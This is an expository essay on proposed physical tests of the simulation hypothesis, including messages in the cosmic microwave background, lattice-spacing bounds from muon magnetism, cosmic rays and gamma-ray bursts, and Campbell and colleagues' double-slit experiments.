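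### A message in the microwave background

A creator might also leave a sign on purpose. In *Message in the Sky* (2006), Hsu and Zee asked where someone who had started the universe would put a message for its inhabitants. They took no position on whether such a being exists. They wanted a place that every advanced civilisation could see, which ruled out the human genome and the rocks of the Grand Canyon. They chose the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled through space since the young universe cooled enough to become transparent.

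The temperature of this radiation varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000. Cosmologists describe the variations with numbers written C_ℓ, each of which gives their strength at an angular scale of roughly 180 degrees divided by ℓ. According to the theory of inflation, the variations began during a very rapid early expansion driven by a field, and their strength depended on the field's potential, the curve relating the field's energy to its value. Hsu and Zee proposed that the creator could add small irregularities to this curve, making the variations stronger than average at some scales, weaker at others and exactly average at the rest, which gives an alphabet of three symbols. The creator would choose the laws at the start and would not have to intervene again.

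They suggested that the message could announce which symmetries govern the fundamental forces. Mathematicians can specify such a symmetry completely with a Cartan matrix, a square table whose entries in the relevant cases are 2, −1 or 0, which suits a three-symbol alphabet. The table for one candidate, E(6), has 36 entries and would take about 57 bits.

A message in the sky could hold only a limited amount of information, because each value of ℓ provides only 2ℓ + 1 independent samples of the variations. No one can measure C_ℓ with a fractional error smaller than √(2/(2ℓ + 1)), so an observer can distinguish roughly √ℓ levels for each C_ℓ. Hsu and Zee multiplied the numbers of levels for every ℓ up to 10,000 and obtained an upper limit of 100,000 bits.

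In *The Real Message in the Sky*, Scott and Zibin reduced this to about 300 bits. They pointed out that the physics of the early universe smooths the spectrum, so neighbouring values of C_ℓ can't carry separate symbols, and that little of the original signal survives at very small scales. They also objected that observers far apart see different parts of the early universe, so they measure somewhat different spectra. Only the underlying average is common to all observers, and almost all the information in the sky is specific to one place and time. Hsu and Zee called the assumptions behind the smaller figure rather arbitrary, but noted that 300 bits would still be enough for the simplest matrices and an outline of how the forces are related. The dependence on location matters less for a simulation built around humanity, since its message might be meant only for us.

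Hippke (2020), in *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum*, looked for such a message in measurements from two satellites, Planck and WMAP. He estimated its capacity at about 1,000 bits. He saw no sign of three separate levels in the data, so he wrote a 1 wherever the measured strength was above the standard cosmological model and a 0 wherever it was below. The data from the two satellites matched on 409 of the first 500 bits. He compared the string with π and other famous constants, searched an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and ran tests for randomness, but found nothing meaningful. The randomness tests could not rule out every message, since the digits of π would probably pass them too, but a creator who wanted all civilisations to read the message would presumably have made it easier to find.

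A readable message would be far stronger evidence than a drifting constant. Chance would produce a particular 57-bit string only about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. Searching for many possible strings raises the odds of a false match, but a long, clear message would still be very unlikely to arise by chance. It would be evidence of a creator, and only indirectly of a computer. Hsu and Zee imagine our universe as a school science experiment, which a student might have made physically rather than simulated.

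### What if the simulators hide their mistakes?

In 2003, before the search for glitches began, Bostrom wrote that a simulator could edit the brains of people who noticed an anomaly, or rewind a few seconds and rerun the simulation without the problem. He repeated this argument in 2025 and added that simulators might avoid anomalies altogether or keep them from having noticeable effects. They could read every simulated mind and might predict where each person was about to look. He compared this with dreaming, in which the brain usually prevents us from noticing even fantastic anomalies.

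His simulators are therefore much more capable than Barrow's, and he also assumes that they want to remain hidden. Someone who ran a world for entertainment might not care whether its inhabitants found signs that it was simulated.

If concealment is perfect, nothing the simulation's inhabitants observe, including the result of any search for signs, counts for or against the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom's case must then rest entirely on background knowledge, including his assumptions about future civilisations, and on the indifference principle. He can still say that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but his example, in which simulators open a window in front of us announcing the truth, requires simulators who choose not to hide.

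Perfect concealment is also difficult. To hide a glitch that many people saw, simulators would have to alter photographs, instrument readings and written records as well as memories, and make them all agree. They could avoid this by running the simulation again from a saved state, because the people in the new run would have no trace of the old one. But the people in the discarded run would have seen the glitch before the simulators ended that run, so the concealment would have failed for them, if only for a few seconds.

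Even if some glitches did get through, most reports of them would still have ordinary causes, such as the hallucinations, false memories and fraud that Bostrom lists. These would occur in a simulated world too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people in an unsimulated world report a glitch at some time, and that real glitches add one report per 100,000 people in a simulated world. The likelihood ratio is then 1.001, so hearing such a report would raise a 50% credence that the world is simulated to about 50.02%. Even if the world were known to be simulated, the chance that the report described a real glitch would be only about one in a thousand.

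This answer works well for strange stories but less well for an anomaly that several laboratories record with different instruments, since the researchers are unlikely to share a hallucination. At first, an undiscovered law of physics or an error common to all the experiments would still be a more likely explanation than a simulation. If researchers ruled those out, Bostrom would have to accept the anomaly as evidence of a simulation, or explain why simulators who could have erased it let so many people measure it.

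## From 2012: Looking for a spacetime lattice

The nuclear physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage avoided the vagueness of Barrow's predictions by assuming a particular method of computing. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), they supposed that our simulators compute space and time on a grid, as physicists already do when they simulate the strong nuclear force. They then calculated how fine the grid must be to have escaped detection.

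The distance between neighbouring grid points is the lattice spacing, b. Particle physicists usually express such a small length as an energy, 1/b, because probing shorter distances requires more energetic particles. An energy of 1 GeV, slightly more than a proton's mass energy, corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. A grid ten times finer has a 1/b ten times larger, so each test below gives a minimum value for 1/b.

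### How physicists compute the strong force

The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of this force, describes both the quarks and the force between them as fields, which have a value at every point in space and time. To make a prediction, physicists must take a weighted sum over all the ways these fields could vary. No computer can handle infinitely many points, so physicists replace a small region of spacetime with a four-dimensional grid. The quark fields sit on the points, and the links between neighbouring points carry the force. Even a finite grid allows too many arrangements of field values to add up, so the program draws a random sample in which arrangements with more weight appear more often. Physicists average over the sample, repeat the calculation with smaller spacings between grid points, and estimate the answer at zero spacing.

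The calculations that Beane and colleagues examined simulated regions 2.4 to 5.8 femtometres wide, with lattice spacings of 0.045 to 0.18 femtometres. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, and a proton is a little under two femtometres across. The computation required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the region and b is the spacing, so doubling the width multiplies it by 32 and halving the spacing multiplies it by 64.

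They plotted how the size of these calculations had grown since 1999 and extended the trend to regions as large as a cell and a human being. "If you make the simulations big enough, something like our universe should emerge," Savage told the University of Washington. This is a bold extrapolation, because by their own formula a region a metre wide would take about 10⁷¹ times as much computation as one 5.8 femtometres wide with the same spacing. But the tests depend only on whether our simulators use a grid, not on whether people will ever run simulations that large.

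### The cheapest grid and its side effect

Beane and colleagues assumed that an early simulator would choose the grid that needs the least computation, with points arranged in cubes and time as a fourth direction. They also assumed it would use the unimproved Wilson action. An action is the formula that determines the weight of each arrangement of the fields. Kenneth Wilson's is the simplest action for particles such as electrons and quarks that doesn't create unwanted copies of them. "Unimproved" means that the simulator has not added terms to cancel the errors the grid introduces.

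When b is small, one can write Wilson's action as the ordinary continuous theory plus corrections in powers of b. The largest correction changes how a particle responds to a magnetic field. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number g. Dirac's equation gives g = 2, and quantum fluctuations raise this by about a tenth of a percent. On Wilson's grid there is a further increase:

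g/2 on the grid = g/2 in continuous space + C × m × b

Here m is the particle's mass and C is a number close to 1. The increase is proportional to the mass, so it is about 207 times larger for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron.

Physicists usually quote (g − 2)/2, the part that Dirac's equation leaves out. In 2012 the measured value for the muon was 2.87 × 10⁻⁹ above the predicted value, a gap of 3.6 times the combined uncertainty. If the grid caused all of it, then:

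1/b = (muon mass − electron mass) / (2.87 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV

The electron's mass appears because the muon prediction used a value of the fine-structure constant α that came from the electron's magnetism, which the grid would also alter. The result corresponds to a spacing of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres. A coarser grid would have produced a larger gap than anyone had seen, so Beane and colleagues treated this spacing as an upper limit. Undiscovered particles could also have produced the gap, so they did not present it as a discovery.

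### What became of the muon's excess

An experiment at Fermilab near Chicago has since measured the muon's magnetism much more precisely. It kept muons circling in a magnetic ring with a radius of about seven metres. A muon's spin turns slightly faster than the muon goes round the ring, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to (g − 2)/2. When a muon decays, it emits a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the muon's spin. The number of energetic positrons reaching the detectors around the ring therefore rises and falls at a rate equal to that difference. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) reported the final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, which reduces the uncertainty of the world average to 124 parts per billion.

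*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) raised the predicted value by 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ compared with the figure that Beane and colleagues used, while the measured value fell by only about 0.2 × 10⁻⁹. The measurement now exceeds the prediction by 0.4 × 10⁻⁹, with an uncertainty of 0.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the gap is no longer significant. A grid could still contribute about 10⁻⁹ without creating a significant discrepancy, which gives a 1/b of at least 10⁸ GeV, about three times the 2012 bound.

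The prediction rose mainly because theorists began to use lattice calculations for the largest quark contribution. This removed the gap that someone might have taken for a sign of a spacetime lattice. Anyone who had trusted the old prediction in 2012 would have set P(E|¬S), the probability of seeing such a gap in an unsimulated world, far too low.

### Two atoms that disagree

The fine-structure constant, α, gave a tighter bound. Physicists can calculate α from the electron's magnetism, but if space is a grid, assuming that it is continuous makes the result slightly wrong. They can also calculate α from the recoil of an atom that absorbs light, and a grid would hardly affect that result. Beane and colleagues estimated that the two values would differ by about 2π times the electron's mass times the grid spacing b. The values available in 2012 differed by (1.9 ± 5.5) × 10⁻¹², which is consistent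 with no difference and gave a lower bound on 1/b of 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

The recoil value came from a 2011 experiment with rubidium atoms. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the standard reference for such numbers, the same laboratory later built a better apparatus and found significant errors in the earlier experiment that it could not correct afterward. The newer recoil measurements are more precise but contradict each other. Caesium atoms gave 1/α = 137.035999046 in 2018, and rubidium atoms gave 137.035999206 in 2020. These values differ by about 5.5 times their combined uncertainty.

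*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) compares the electron's measured (g − 2)/2 with the predictions from the caesium and rubidium values. The measurement was 8.4 × 10⁻¹³ below the caesium prediction and 5.1 × 10⁻¹³ above the rubidium one. Wilson's grid would make the electron a stronger magnet, so it could account for the rubidium gap, which was only 1.7 times its uncertainty, but not the caesium gap. The grid also could not explain why the caesium and rubidium values disagree, because it would leave both recoil measurements almost unchanged.

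Until physicists resolve the disagreement, the electron can't improve the bound much. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) conclude that unknown effects could still change the electron's (g − 2)/2 by up to 1.0 × 10⁻¹². Dividing the electron's mass by this figure gives a 1/b of at least 5 × 10⁸ GeV, hardly better than in 2012. They expect a resolution to improve the sensitivity to 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, which would raise the bound to about 3 × 10⁹ GeV. In *Probing the local dispersion of k-vectors in situ with a Bose-Einstein Condensate* (May 2026), Gaudout, a member of the rubidium group, still listed the disagreement as a reason for further measurements.

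### Why direction matters on a grid

Magnetism is a poor way to identify a grid, because many other things could alter it slightly. A grid also makes a particle's energy depend on the direction in which the particle moves, an effect that is much harder to imitate.

In continuous space, a massless particle's energy E equals its momentum k, in units where the speed of light is 1. The direction makes no difference. For a boson, the family of particles that includes photons, a cubic grid replaces this rule with:

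sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2) + (bm/2)²

The three values of k are the components of the momentum along the grid's three axes. Suppose a massless particle has total momentum 1/b. If it moves along an axis, one component is 1/b and the others are zero. The right side is sin²(0.5), or about 0.230, and solving for E gives 0.925/b. If it moves along the body diagonal, from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner, each component is 0.577/b. The right side is then 3 × sin²(0.289), or about 0.243, and E is 0.950/b. In continuous space, E would be 1/b in both cases. The grid lowers the energy in every direction, but by less along the diagonal, so the particle has about 2.7% more energy when it moves along the diagonal than when it moves along an axis.

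At smaller momenta, the formula gives approximately:

E ≈ k × [1 − (bk)²/12] along an axis

E ≈ k × [1 − (bk)²/18] along the body diagonal

The gap between them is a fraction (bk)²/36 of the energy, so at a tenth of the momentum the fraction is a hundred times smaller. The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons to about 6,800 GeV. If 1/b were 10¹¹ GeV, the gap at that energy would be about one part in 10¹⁶.

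Pixels in spacetime would violate the symmetries of physics, and Aaronson has complained that physicists would have noticed this long ago. That is true of a coarse grid, but the violation from a fine one shrinks so quickly at lower energies that laboratories could miss it. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson also describes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's objection that a lattice of bits can't reproduce Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same in all directions and for all observers in steady motion. He doesn't think this is a special difficulty for the simulation hypothesis. The formula partly supports him, because a grid can imitate the symmetry as closely as its builder's computing resources allow.

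Beane and colleagues regarded cubic anisotropy, a dependence on direction with the symmetry of a cube, as the most telling sign of a lattice. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn but not after a turn of ten degrees. Energies on a cubic grid have the same symmetry, and are lowest along the six directions of the axes and highest towards the eight corners. A new kind of particle could change the muon's magnetism without favouring any direction, and a field that filled space and pointed one way would favour a single direction, but neither would produce this pattern.

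The grid would affect atoms far too weakly to measure. With a 1/b of 10⁸ GeV, it would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts (eV). The search therefore needs the most energetic particles available.

### Cosmic rays

A grid limits a particle's energy because the grid can't carry a wave shorter than two spacings. In the boson formula, the limit is about 1.8/b along an axis and 2.6/b towards a corner. The corresponding formula for electrons and quarks on Wilson's grid gives about 1.1/b and 1.9/b. Beane and colleagues used 1/b as a rough limit in every case.

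The most energetic known particles are cosmic rays, mostly atomic nuclei that reach Earth from space. Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin predicted in 1966 that very few would arrive above a certain energy. A proton above that energy can create new particles when it hits a photon of the cosmic microwave background, and it loses energy each time. Observatories see the numbers drop steeply, as predicted. If the grid's energy limit were below this cutoff, the drop would come at a lower energy. Beane and colleagues concluded that 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing b is no more than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres.

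Their preprint puts the cutoff near 6 × 10²⁰ eV, or 6 × 10¹¹ GeV, which is about ten times too high. The usual figure is about 5 × 10¹⁹ eV, and Physics World gives 4 × 10¹⁹ eV. The preprint's figure is close to what its collision formula gives for a photon with quite low energy for the background radiation. Rarer, more energetic photons in that radiation can stop slower protons. The mistake matters little to the bound, which the paper gives only to the nearest power of ten. The bound was the same when a journal published the paper in 2014. With the lower cutoff, 1/b must be at least about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV.

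Individual particles can exceed the cutoff if they come from nearby. In 2021 the Telescope Array in Utah recorded a cosmic ray of about 2.4 × 10²⁰ eV. If it was a proton that obeyed Wilson's formula, 1/b would have to be at least 1.2 × 10¹¹ GeV.

That condition is doubtful, because a proton consists of quarks and gluons. Beane and colleagues acknowledged that composite particles would follow a more complicated rule, but assumed the simple one for all particles. The simple rule can't hold for composite objects in general. An energy of 10¹¹ GeV is only 16 joules, and a bacterium's mass alone is equivalent to more than that, so the limit must apply to the constituents. Quarks and gluons share a proton's energy, so the real bound may be several times lower.

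The bound would be lower still for heavier nuclei, and measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina suggest that these make up much of the highest-energy radiation. An iron nucleus at the cutoff has only about 10⁹ GeV for each of its 56 protons and neutrons, so a bound based on such nuclei would be little better than the one from the fine-structure constant.

The directions of cosmic rays could provide evidence for a grid as well as limits on it. If 1/b were close to the cutoff, the grid would help cause the drop, and the most energetic rays would show the cubic pattern. If 1/b were much higher, collisions with the microwave background would slow the rays before the grid had much effect on them, so this test would not reveal the grid.

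In 2017 the Pierre Auger Collaboration reported that cosmic rays above 8 × 10¹⁸ eV come somewhat more often from one side of the sky than from the other. Later data contain hints of an excess at higher energies around certain nearby galaxies. Neither pattern has the symmetry of a cube. A cubic pattern would be the same in opposite directions, so it would not have an excess on only one side of the sky. Cosmic rays above the cutoff are so rare that a weak cubic pattern could exist undetected. Franco Vazza later used cosmic rays and neutrinos to estimate how much energy a simulation of our universe would need.

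### Light from an exploding star

The problem of composite particles doesn't arise for photons, which have no known parts. On a cubic grid, higher-energy photons travel slightly slower than lower-energy ones. Under the boson formula, a photon is slower than the usual speed of light by a fraction (bk)²/4 along an axis and (bk)²/6 along the body diagonal.

In October 2022 the LHAASO observatory in China recorded thousands of very energetic photons from a gamma-ray burst, the explosion of a distant star. The light had travelled for about two billion years. If 1/b were 10¹¹ GeV, a photon of 5,000 GeV should have arrived roughly half a minute after low-energy photons that left at the same time. The LHAASO Collaboration looked for such delays in the burst's rise and fall and found none. Its 2024 limit on slowing that grows with the square of the energy corresponds to a 1/b of at least 2 to 3 ×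 10¹¹ GeV.

This bound is slightly stricter than the original cosmic-ray bound and rests on firmer assumptions. The burst's light travelled in only one direction relative to the grid, but this barely affects the bound because the slowing differs by a factor of only 1.5 between an axis and a diagonal.

Physicists have set even tighter limits on differences in top speed between kinds of particle, down to about one part in 10²². Beane and colleagues explain that those limits don't carry over directly, because they are based on the assumption that each kind of particle has its own fixed top speed, whereas on a grid the speed depends on momentum. A proton whose top speed exceeded that of light would lose energy by emitting photons in empty space. Beane and colleagues searched numerically for cases in which their grid would allow this emission and found none.

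### Would a simulator use such a grid?

Human physicists already know how to remove much of the evidence. Adding the Sheikholeslami-Wohlert term cancels the main error in a particle's magnetism, and other kinds of grid avoid this error almost entirely. Beane and colleagues concede that probably only the very earliest simulations of universes would lack such improvements. With these improvements, the remaining error in the muon test would be roughly (mb)² instead of mb, and the bound on 1/b would fall from 10⁸ GeV to about 3,000 GeV, less than the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider.

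Further terms can also weaken the dependence on direction. But no correction lets a grid carry infinitely short waves, so the limit on energy remains. Beane and colleagues therefore argue that simulators with finite resources must leave some trace that the beings they simulate could in principle discover. The trace could still be hard to find in practice. If 1/b were 10¹⁵ GeV, the limit would be thousands of times higher than the energy of any particle ever recorded.

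Bostrom makes the same point about improved grids and adds that a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be very wasteful. If 1/b were 10¹¹ GeV, each cubic metre would contain about 10⁸⁰ grid points, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects simulators to use AI to produce convincing sensations from a crude model of each person's surroundings.

This objection is strong if the simulators mainly want to recreate human history. Beane and colleagues instead imagined physicists simulating some of the roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ universes that string theory may allow, to see how they turn out. Those physicists would want the results to follow from the laws and would gain nothing by faking them for any inhabitants. Beane and colleagues also point out that the grid is the only known way to define the theory of the strong force consistently, so it may be more than a crude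 approximation.

Like human physicists, simulators of either kind could save computation by using a fine mesh where a lot is happening and a coarse one elsewhere. This might make the search easier, because cosmic rays and gamma rays spend nearly all their journey in almost empty space, where the mesh would be coarsest.

Even so, anyone who agrees with Bostrom will give grid methods little weight in the sum over methods, so failing to find a grid will barely change their credence that we are simulated.

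A commenter named Moshe raises a different difficulty under Aaronson's post on fermion doubling. A lattice calculation consists of many runs, none of which looks like anything that happens in nature. Physicists afterwards use statistical analysis to extract the physical answer, which is a faint signal, so it is hard to see where in this process the inhabitants would live. Aaronson replies that if God has to run many random trials, that might be just an implementation detail. Beane and colleagues mention a simpler way out, another form of lattice theory that follows a quantum system through time. It requires too much computation for present computers, but it is much closer to what people usually mean by a simulated world.

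### The trouble with left-handed particles

Wilson's grid has a more serious problem. Nobody knows how to run all of known physics on it, because of fermion doubling. The equation for fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks, depends on how steeply the field changes from place to place. On a grid, the simplest way to measure the steepness at a point is to compare the field's values at the neighbouring points on either side. For a wave of momentum k, this gives sin(bk)/b where the continuous theory has k.

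The two agree for long waves. But sin(bk)/b falls back to zero at k = π/b, where the field changes sign from each point to the next. The two neighbours of any point then have the same value, so the difference between them is zero. On the grid, this jagged wave therefore behaves like a smooth one, and a second low-mass particle appears that the original theory did not contain. This doubling happens in each direction, so in four dimensions one particle becomes sixteen.

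Wilson's action makes the unwanted copies so heavy that they have no effect at ordinary energies. In doing so, it ties together the left-handed and right-handed versions of each particle, which differ in how their spin relates to their motion. This is not a problem for electromagnetism or the strong force, which treat both versions alike, but Chien-Shiung Wu found in 1956 that the weak force acts preferentially on left-handed particles. A theory with this property is called chiral.

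The physicist David Tong used the doubling problem in a lecture to argue that we do not live in a simulation. Aaronson reports that Tong quickly admitted this was clickbait. Physicists have several ways to deal with doubling, but no proof that any of them always works. One method adds an extra dimension of space and places the real particles on its boundaries, where the left-handed and right-handed versions can be kept apart. Even if every grid failed, another method of computing might work. Aaronson concludes that doubling is almost certainly not a fundamental obstacle to simulating physics on a computer.

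Doubling weakens the 2012 tests more than it weakens the simulation hypothesis. Beane and colleagues considered only electromagnetism and said their magnetic bounds would remain estimates until someone can put a chiral theory on a grid. But the extra magnetism arises because Wilson's action mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. A grid that could handle the weak force would have to keep them apart, so it would probably produce little or no extra magnetism. The muon and electron tests are therefore most sensitive to a kind of grid that, as far as anyone knows, could not run our universe. The tests that use energy and direction are less affected, because a chiral grid would still have axes and a shortest wavelength.

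### A grid that nobody built

If physicists found a cubic pattern in the highest-energy cosmic rays, the explanation might simply be that space is discrete, with no computer underneath. Some theorists have already proposed that space consists of nodes and links about a Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) apart, the scale at which they expect both gravity and quantum theory to matter.

A believer in the simulation hypothesis could reply that such a grid would look more like a programmer's choice than a law of nature. It would be about a hundred million times coarser than the Planck length, and its cubes would line up across billions of light years. Programmers like cubes because they make the calculation easy, and nobody has given a reason why space should be divided into them. This would make the likelihood ratio greater than 1, but nobody can say by how much. Cubic lattices also form without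 a designer. The atoms in table salt form one, and the energy of an electron inside it depends on direction, much as a particle's energy would on the spacetime grid, so a reasoner living in a salt crystal would be wrong to infer a programmer from this.

A good way for human modellers to tell an artefact from a law is to run the program again with a different spacing. If the result changes with the spacing, it contains an artefact, which physicists remove by estimating the value at zero spacing (b = 0). *FLAG Review 2024* (2024), which grades lattice calculations for other physicists, gives its best rating for this step only to calculations that use at least three spacings, two of them below 0.1 femtometres. It requires one more spacing if the action is unimproved.

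*Validating the Universe in a Box* (Smeenk and Gallagher, 2020) describes how cosmologists do something similar when they simulate the growth of galaxies. They vary the mass of the simulated particles, the length of each time step, and a setting that weakens gravity at short distances so that close encounters don't produce unrealistic accelerations. Even so, when simulations predicted many more small galaxies around the Milky Way than astronomers had found, cosmologists had trouble telling whether the surplus came from the program or the physics. A result can also stay the same across runs because errors cancel. One apparently reliable feature, a steep rise in density at the centres of clumps of dark matter, came from simulations that violated the conservation of energy. Smeenk and Gallagher therefore recommend that modellers also test their programs on simple cases with known exact answers.

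Emmy can't do any of this from inside. She sees one run with one spacing, and she has no exact answer from outside to compare it with. Her closest substitute is to vary the energy of the particles she studies. The grid's effects depend on the spacing b multiplied by the momentum k, so doubling a particle's momentum has the same proportional effect as doubling the spacing. If she saw a cubic pattern that became four times stronger whenever the energy doubled, she could work out b.

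But an unknown law acting at very short distances could produce effects that grow in the same way. A modeller can distinguish the effects of a lattice from those of such a law by changing the spacing while keeping the laws the same. Emmy can't change the spacing any more than she can change the laws, so she would have good reason to count it as one of them.

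## 2017 to 2020: Looking for signs that the simulator saves effort

A simulator that computed the whole observable universe on a fine grid would use nearly all its computation on empty space. A simulator with limited resources might instead compute only what the inhabitants are about to notice, as a video game does. Between 2017 and 2020, several writers designed tests based on this premise. If the simulator takes such shortcuts, an experimenter might detect something it left out, or give it a task for which no shortcut exists.

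In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) looked for signs that the simulator leaves something out. Tom Campbell is a former NASA physicist, and Houman Owhadi is a mathematician at Caltech. They assume that the system running our world is finite and uses as little computation as possible. It would therefore render on demand, computing details only when an observer inside the world looks. Their model is the game *No Man's Sky*, which has over 18 quintillion planets and creates each one only when a player needs to see it. The computation such a world requires depends on how many players it has and how much detail they can see, so the universe could look arbitrarily large without requiring more.

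Campbell and colleagues think a simulation would explain some oddities of quantum physics. For example, measurements on two entangled particles can be linked however far apart the particles are. Changing two stored values takes a computer the same work whether the particles are a metre or a light year apart. But ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the same links, so they can't count as evidence for a simulation. Campbell and colleagues therefore looked for experiments for which the two accounts predict different results.

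### Two flash drives and a coin

They started from the double-slit experiment, in which physicists fire particles one at a time at a barrier with two slits and record where each lands on a screen. After many particles, the screen shows stripes called interference fringes. If a detector registers which slit each particle goes through, the fringes disappear.

In the proposed variant, the detector stays on. A computer saves the slit data on one USB flash drive and the landing positions on another, and nobody looks at either. The experimenters repeat this until they have many pairs of drives. They toss a coin for each pair, and on heads they destroy the drive with the slit data, leaving no trace of the data, including on the computer. They open the drives with the landing positions only after this.

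In quantum mechanics, each route to the screen has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex, and the square of its size is a probability. Suppose a particle's amplitude for reaching one narrow strip of the screen is 0.1 through the left slit and −0.1 through the right. Without a detector, the amplitudes add up to zero and no particles land there. At another strip both amplitudes are 0.1, so the probability is 0.2², or 0.04. A detector ends up in a different state for each slit, so the two routes no longer lead to the same final situation and their amplitudes no longer add. The probabilities add instead, giving 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 at both strips, so the fringes disappear.

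Destroying a drive later doesn't change this sum, so standard quantum mechanics predicts no fringes on any of the drives. Campbell and colleagues predict fringes on the drives whose partners the experimenters destroyed. The computer saved the landing positions before the coin toss, so on their view the pattern isn't fixed until someone opens the file.

A reader in London had put almost the same coin-toss experiment to a physicist at the University of Illinois a year earlier. The physicist replied, in the University of Illinois' *Quantum Measurement* (2016), that fringes vanish if anything at all differs according to the path, whether or not anyone could read it. Destroying data in the usual sense leaves such differences behind, and they cannot all be removed once an ordinary record exists. If Campbell and colleagues find no fringes, they could therefore still defend their hypothesis by saying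 that some trace of the data survived.

### Erasing the path for real

Physicists can erase path information when a single particle carries it. In 2000 Kim and colleagues created entangled pairs of photons in which the second photon carried information about the first one's path. One detector recorded where the first photon landed. The second photon went at random either to detectors that revealed the first one's path or to detectors where the two possible paths merged, which erased that information.

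When the experimenters sorted the landing positions by what had happened to the second photon, they found fringes in the groups whose path information was gone. But *Taming the Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* (2017) explains that one group has bright stripes where the other has dark ones, so together they make a plain clump. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) adds that the unsorted landing positions never show fringes, whatever happens to the second photon. If they did, someone could send instant messages by choosing what to do with a distant photon. Physicists still argue about how to interpret the experiment, as *A Standard Quantum Mechanical Treatment to Rationalize the Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser* (2026) notes, but standard theory predicts these patterns.

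Two other proposals by Campbell and colleagues conflict with this. In one, the experimenters switch off the detectors that reveal the path, or the recording of their signals, and expect fringes to appear in the unsorted landing positions. If that worked, switching distant equipment on and off would send the kind of message that quantum mechanics forbids.

In the other test, the experimenter has a switch that controls whether the path information survives. Campbell and colleagues expect fringes if she waits until the information is gone before looking at the landing position, and possibly none if she looks first. They argue that the test is likely to succeed because the only possible outcomes are discontinuities in the rendering or paradoxes. But standard quantum mechanics predicts no fringes in the unsorted data in either case, so finding none would be an ordinary result with a likelihood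 ratio of about 1, and it would be wrong to call it a glitch.

In July 2024 Campbell's organisation announced that two teams were carrying out the first of five experiments. According to PRLog's *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (2024), one was at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona and the other at a Canadian university that wished to remain anonymous. Felton's *Controversial Physicists Say They Are About To Test Whether We're Living In A Simulation* (2024) reported that the project had raised money on Kickstarter. Neither team appears to have published results by late 2026.

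### Does anyone have to look?

Campbell holds that consciousness is fundamental and that the simulation does not produce it. In his view, people resemble Alexei, who plays his game from outside. Bostrom's simulated people resemble Emmy, because the computer produces their minds along with everything else. A failure of Campbell's tests would therefore provide little evidence about Bostrom's hypothesis.

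Physicists object to giving the observer this role because ordinary matter can remove the interference pattern without one. MIT News' *Famous double-slit experiment holds up when stripped to its quantum essentials* describes a 2025 experiment in which single atoms served as the slits. A passing photon nudges an atom, and the more loosely laser light holds the atom, the more clearly the nudge registers the photon's path. The more information about the path the atoms held, the fainter the interference fringes became, exactly as quantum theory predicts, although nobody read that information from the atoms. In *Variations of the Double Slit?*, a Physics Forums discussion of Campbell's proposal, a physicist replying to skewzme made the same point about detectors whose output nobody records. The physicist argued that something in the detector must change when a particle passes, or it wouldn't be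 detecting anything.

The idea that consciousness makes a quantum system settle on one result goes back to John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, though Wigner later gave it up. Even if the idea were right, the flash drives would show no fringes. The slit data differ for the two routes before anyone looks, so the probabilities are the same whether the system settles at the detector or in the reader's mind. The proposal by Campbell and colleagues requires a change in the predictions of quantum mechanics, which is a much bolder claim than Wigner's.

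Campbell and colleagues also predict that slit data stored on a flash drive would remove the fringes even if nobody had read it, but that a person who watched the slits and wrote nothing down would not. This distinction is odd because a memory is a physical record too, so quantum mechanics treats the two alike. They do list this among the points that need testing.

In *Observer influence on quantum interference*, researchers at a parapsychology institute looked directly for an effect of attention. They gave optical devices to 47 people experienced in focusing their attention. The devices measured whether part of an interference pattern changed when the participants observed a signal based on it. The combined data did not support the researchers' three preregistered hypotheses.

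### Probabilities below zero

Quantum mechanics would be a strange choice for a simulator trying to save effort, because it is so hard to simulate on ordinary computers. Quantum Monte Carlo, one of the main methods physicists use, replaces a quantum system with a classical one that has an extra dimension, and gives each possible arrangement of the classical system a weight. If all the weights are positive, the program can treat them as probabilities and sample arrangements at random, much as physicists do when they simulate the strong force.

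For many systems, however, some weights are negative or complex. As *Machine learning quantum phases of matter beyond the fermion sign problem* explains, one can't then read them as probabilities: a program can't pick an arrangement minus 3% of the time. This is the sign problem. A common way around it is to sample according to the size of each weight p and keep track of the signs separately. The difficulty then depends on the average sign:

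average sign = (sum of all p) / (sum of all |p|)

If the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, the average sign is close to zero and hard to distinguish from random noise. With an average sign of 0.01, a program needs about a million independent samples to measure it to within 10%. The average typically shrinks exponentially as the system grows. If doubling the system's size reduced it to 0.0001, the program would need about ten billion samples.

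Physicists can sometimes remove the negative weights by describing the system differently, but finding the right description can be very hard. *On the computational complexity of curing non-stoquastic Hamiltonians* proves that for certain simple kinds of redescription this search is NP-complete, which means that no known method for it stays fast as the problem gets larger.

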